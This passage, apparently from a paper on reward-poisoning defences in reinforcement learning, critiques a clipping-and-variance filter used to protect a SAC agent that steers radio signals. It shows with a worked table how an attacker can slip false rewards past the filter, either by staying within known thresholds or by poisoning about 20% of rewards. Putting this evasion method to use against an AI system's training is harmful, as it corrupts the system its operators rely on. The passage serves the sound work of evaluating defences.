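Some recent defences give up guarantees for speed. Tashman and Cherkaoui train SAC to control a surface that reflects radio signals towards receivers, in a network where devices share frequencies with licensed users. They consider most existing defences too slow for this, or impractical because they require several environments. Bouhaddi and Adi's defence, for example, trains in several environments and uses variance to detect poisoning. Tashman and Cherkaoui instead clip rewards to a fixed range and filter out unusual ones using the rewards' mean and variance.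 They report that this maintained the network's performance under attack.

An attacker who knew the clipping range and the filter's threshold could stay within both. Even an attacker who didn't know them might get past a simple filter by poisoning enough rewards at once. Suppose a robot's true rewards average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1, the attacker subtracts 25 from some of them, and the filter rejects any reward more than three standard deviations from the recent mean.

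| Share of recent rewards poisoned | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance of a poisoned reward from the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.25 | 2.7 | 9.2 standard deviations |
| 5% | 2.25 | 5.5 | 4.3 standard deviations |
| 20% | −1.5 | 10.0 | 2.0 standard deviations |

The filter catches every false reward when they make up 1% or 5% of all rewards, but none at 20%, because they have then widened the normal range enough to fall within it. Action evasion could easily reach 20% early in training. The operator could prevent the widening by computing the mean and variance from rewards known to be genuine, but the defence would then depend on having a source of such rewards.

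The filter can also do harm when nobody is attacking. In a maze where the only reward comes at the goal, an agent that has just begun to learn sees thousands of zeros and then a single 1. By the same three-standard-deviation rule, that 1 is an outlier, so the filter would discard the only useful signal the agent has received.
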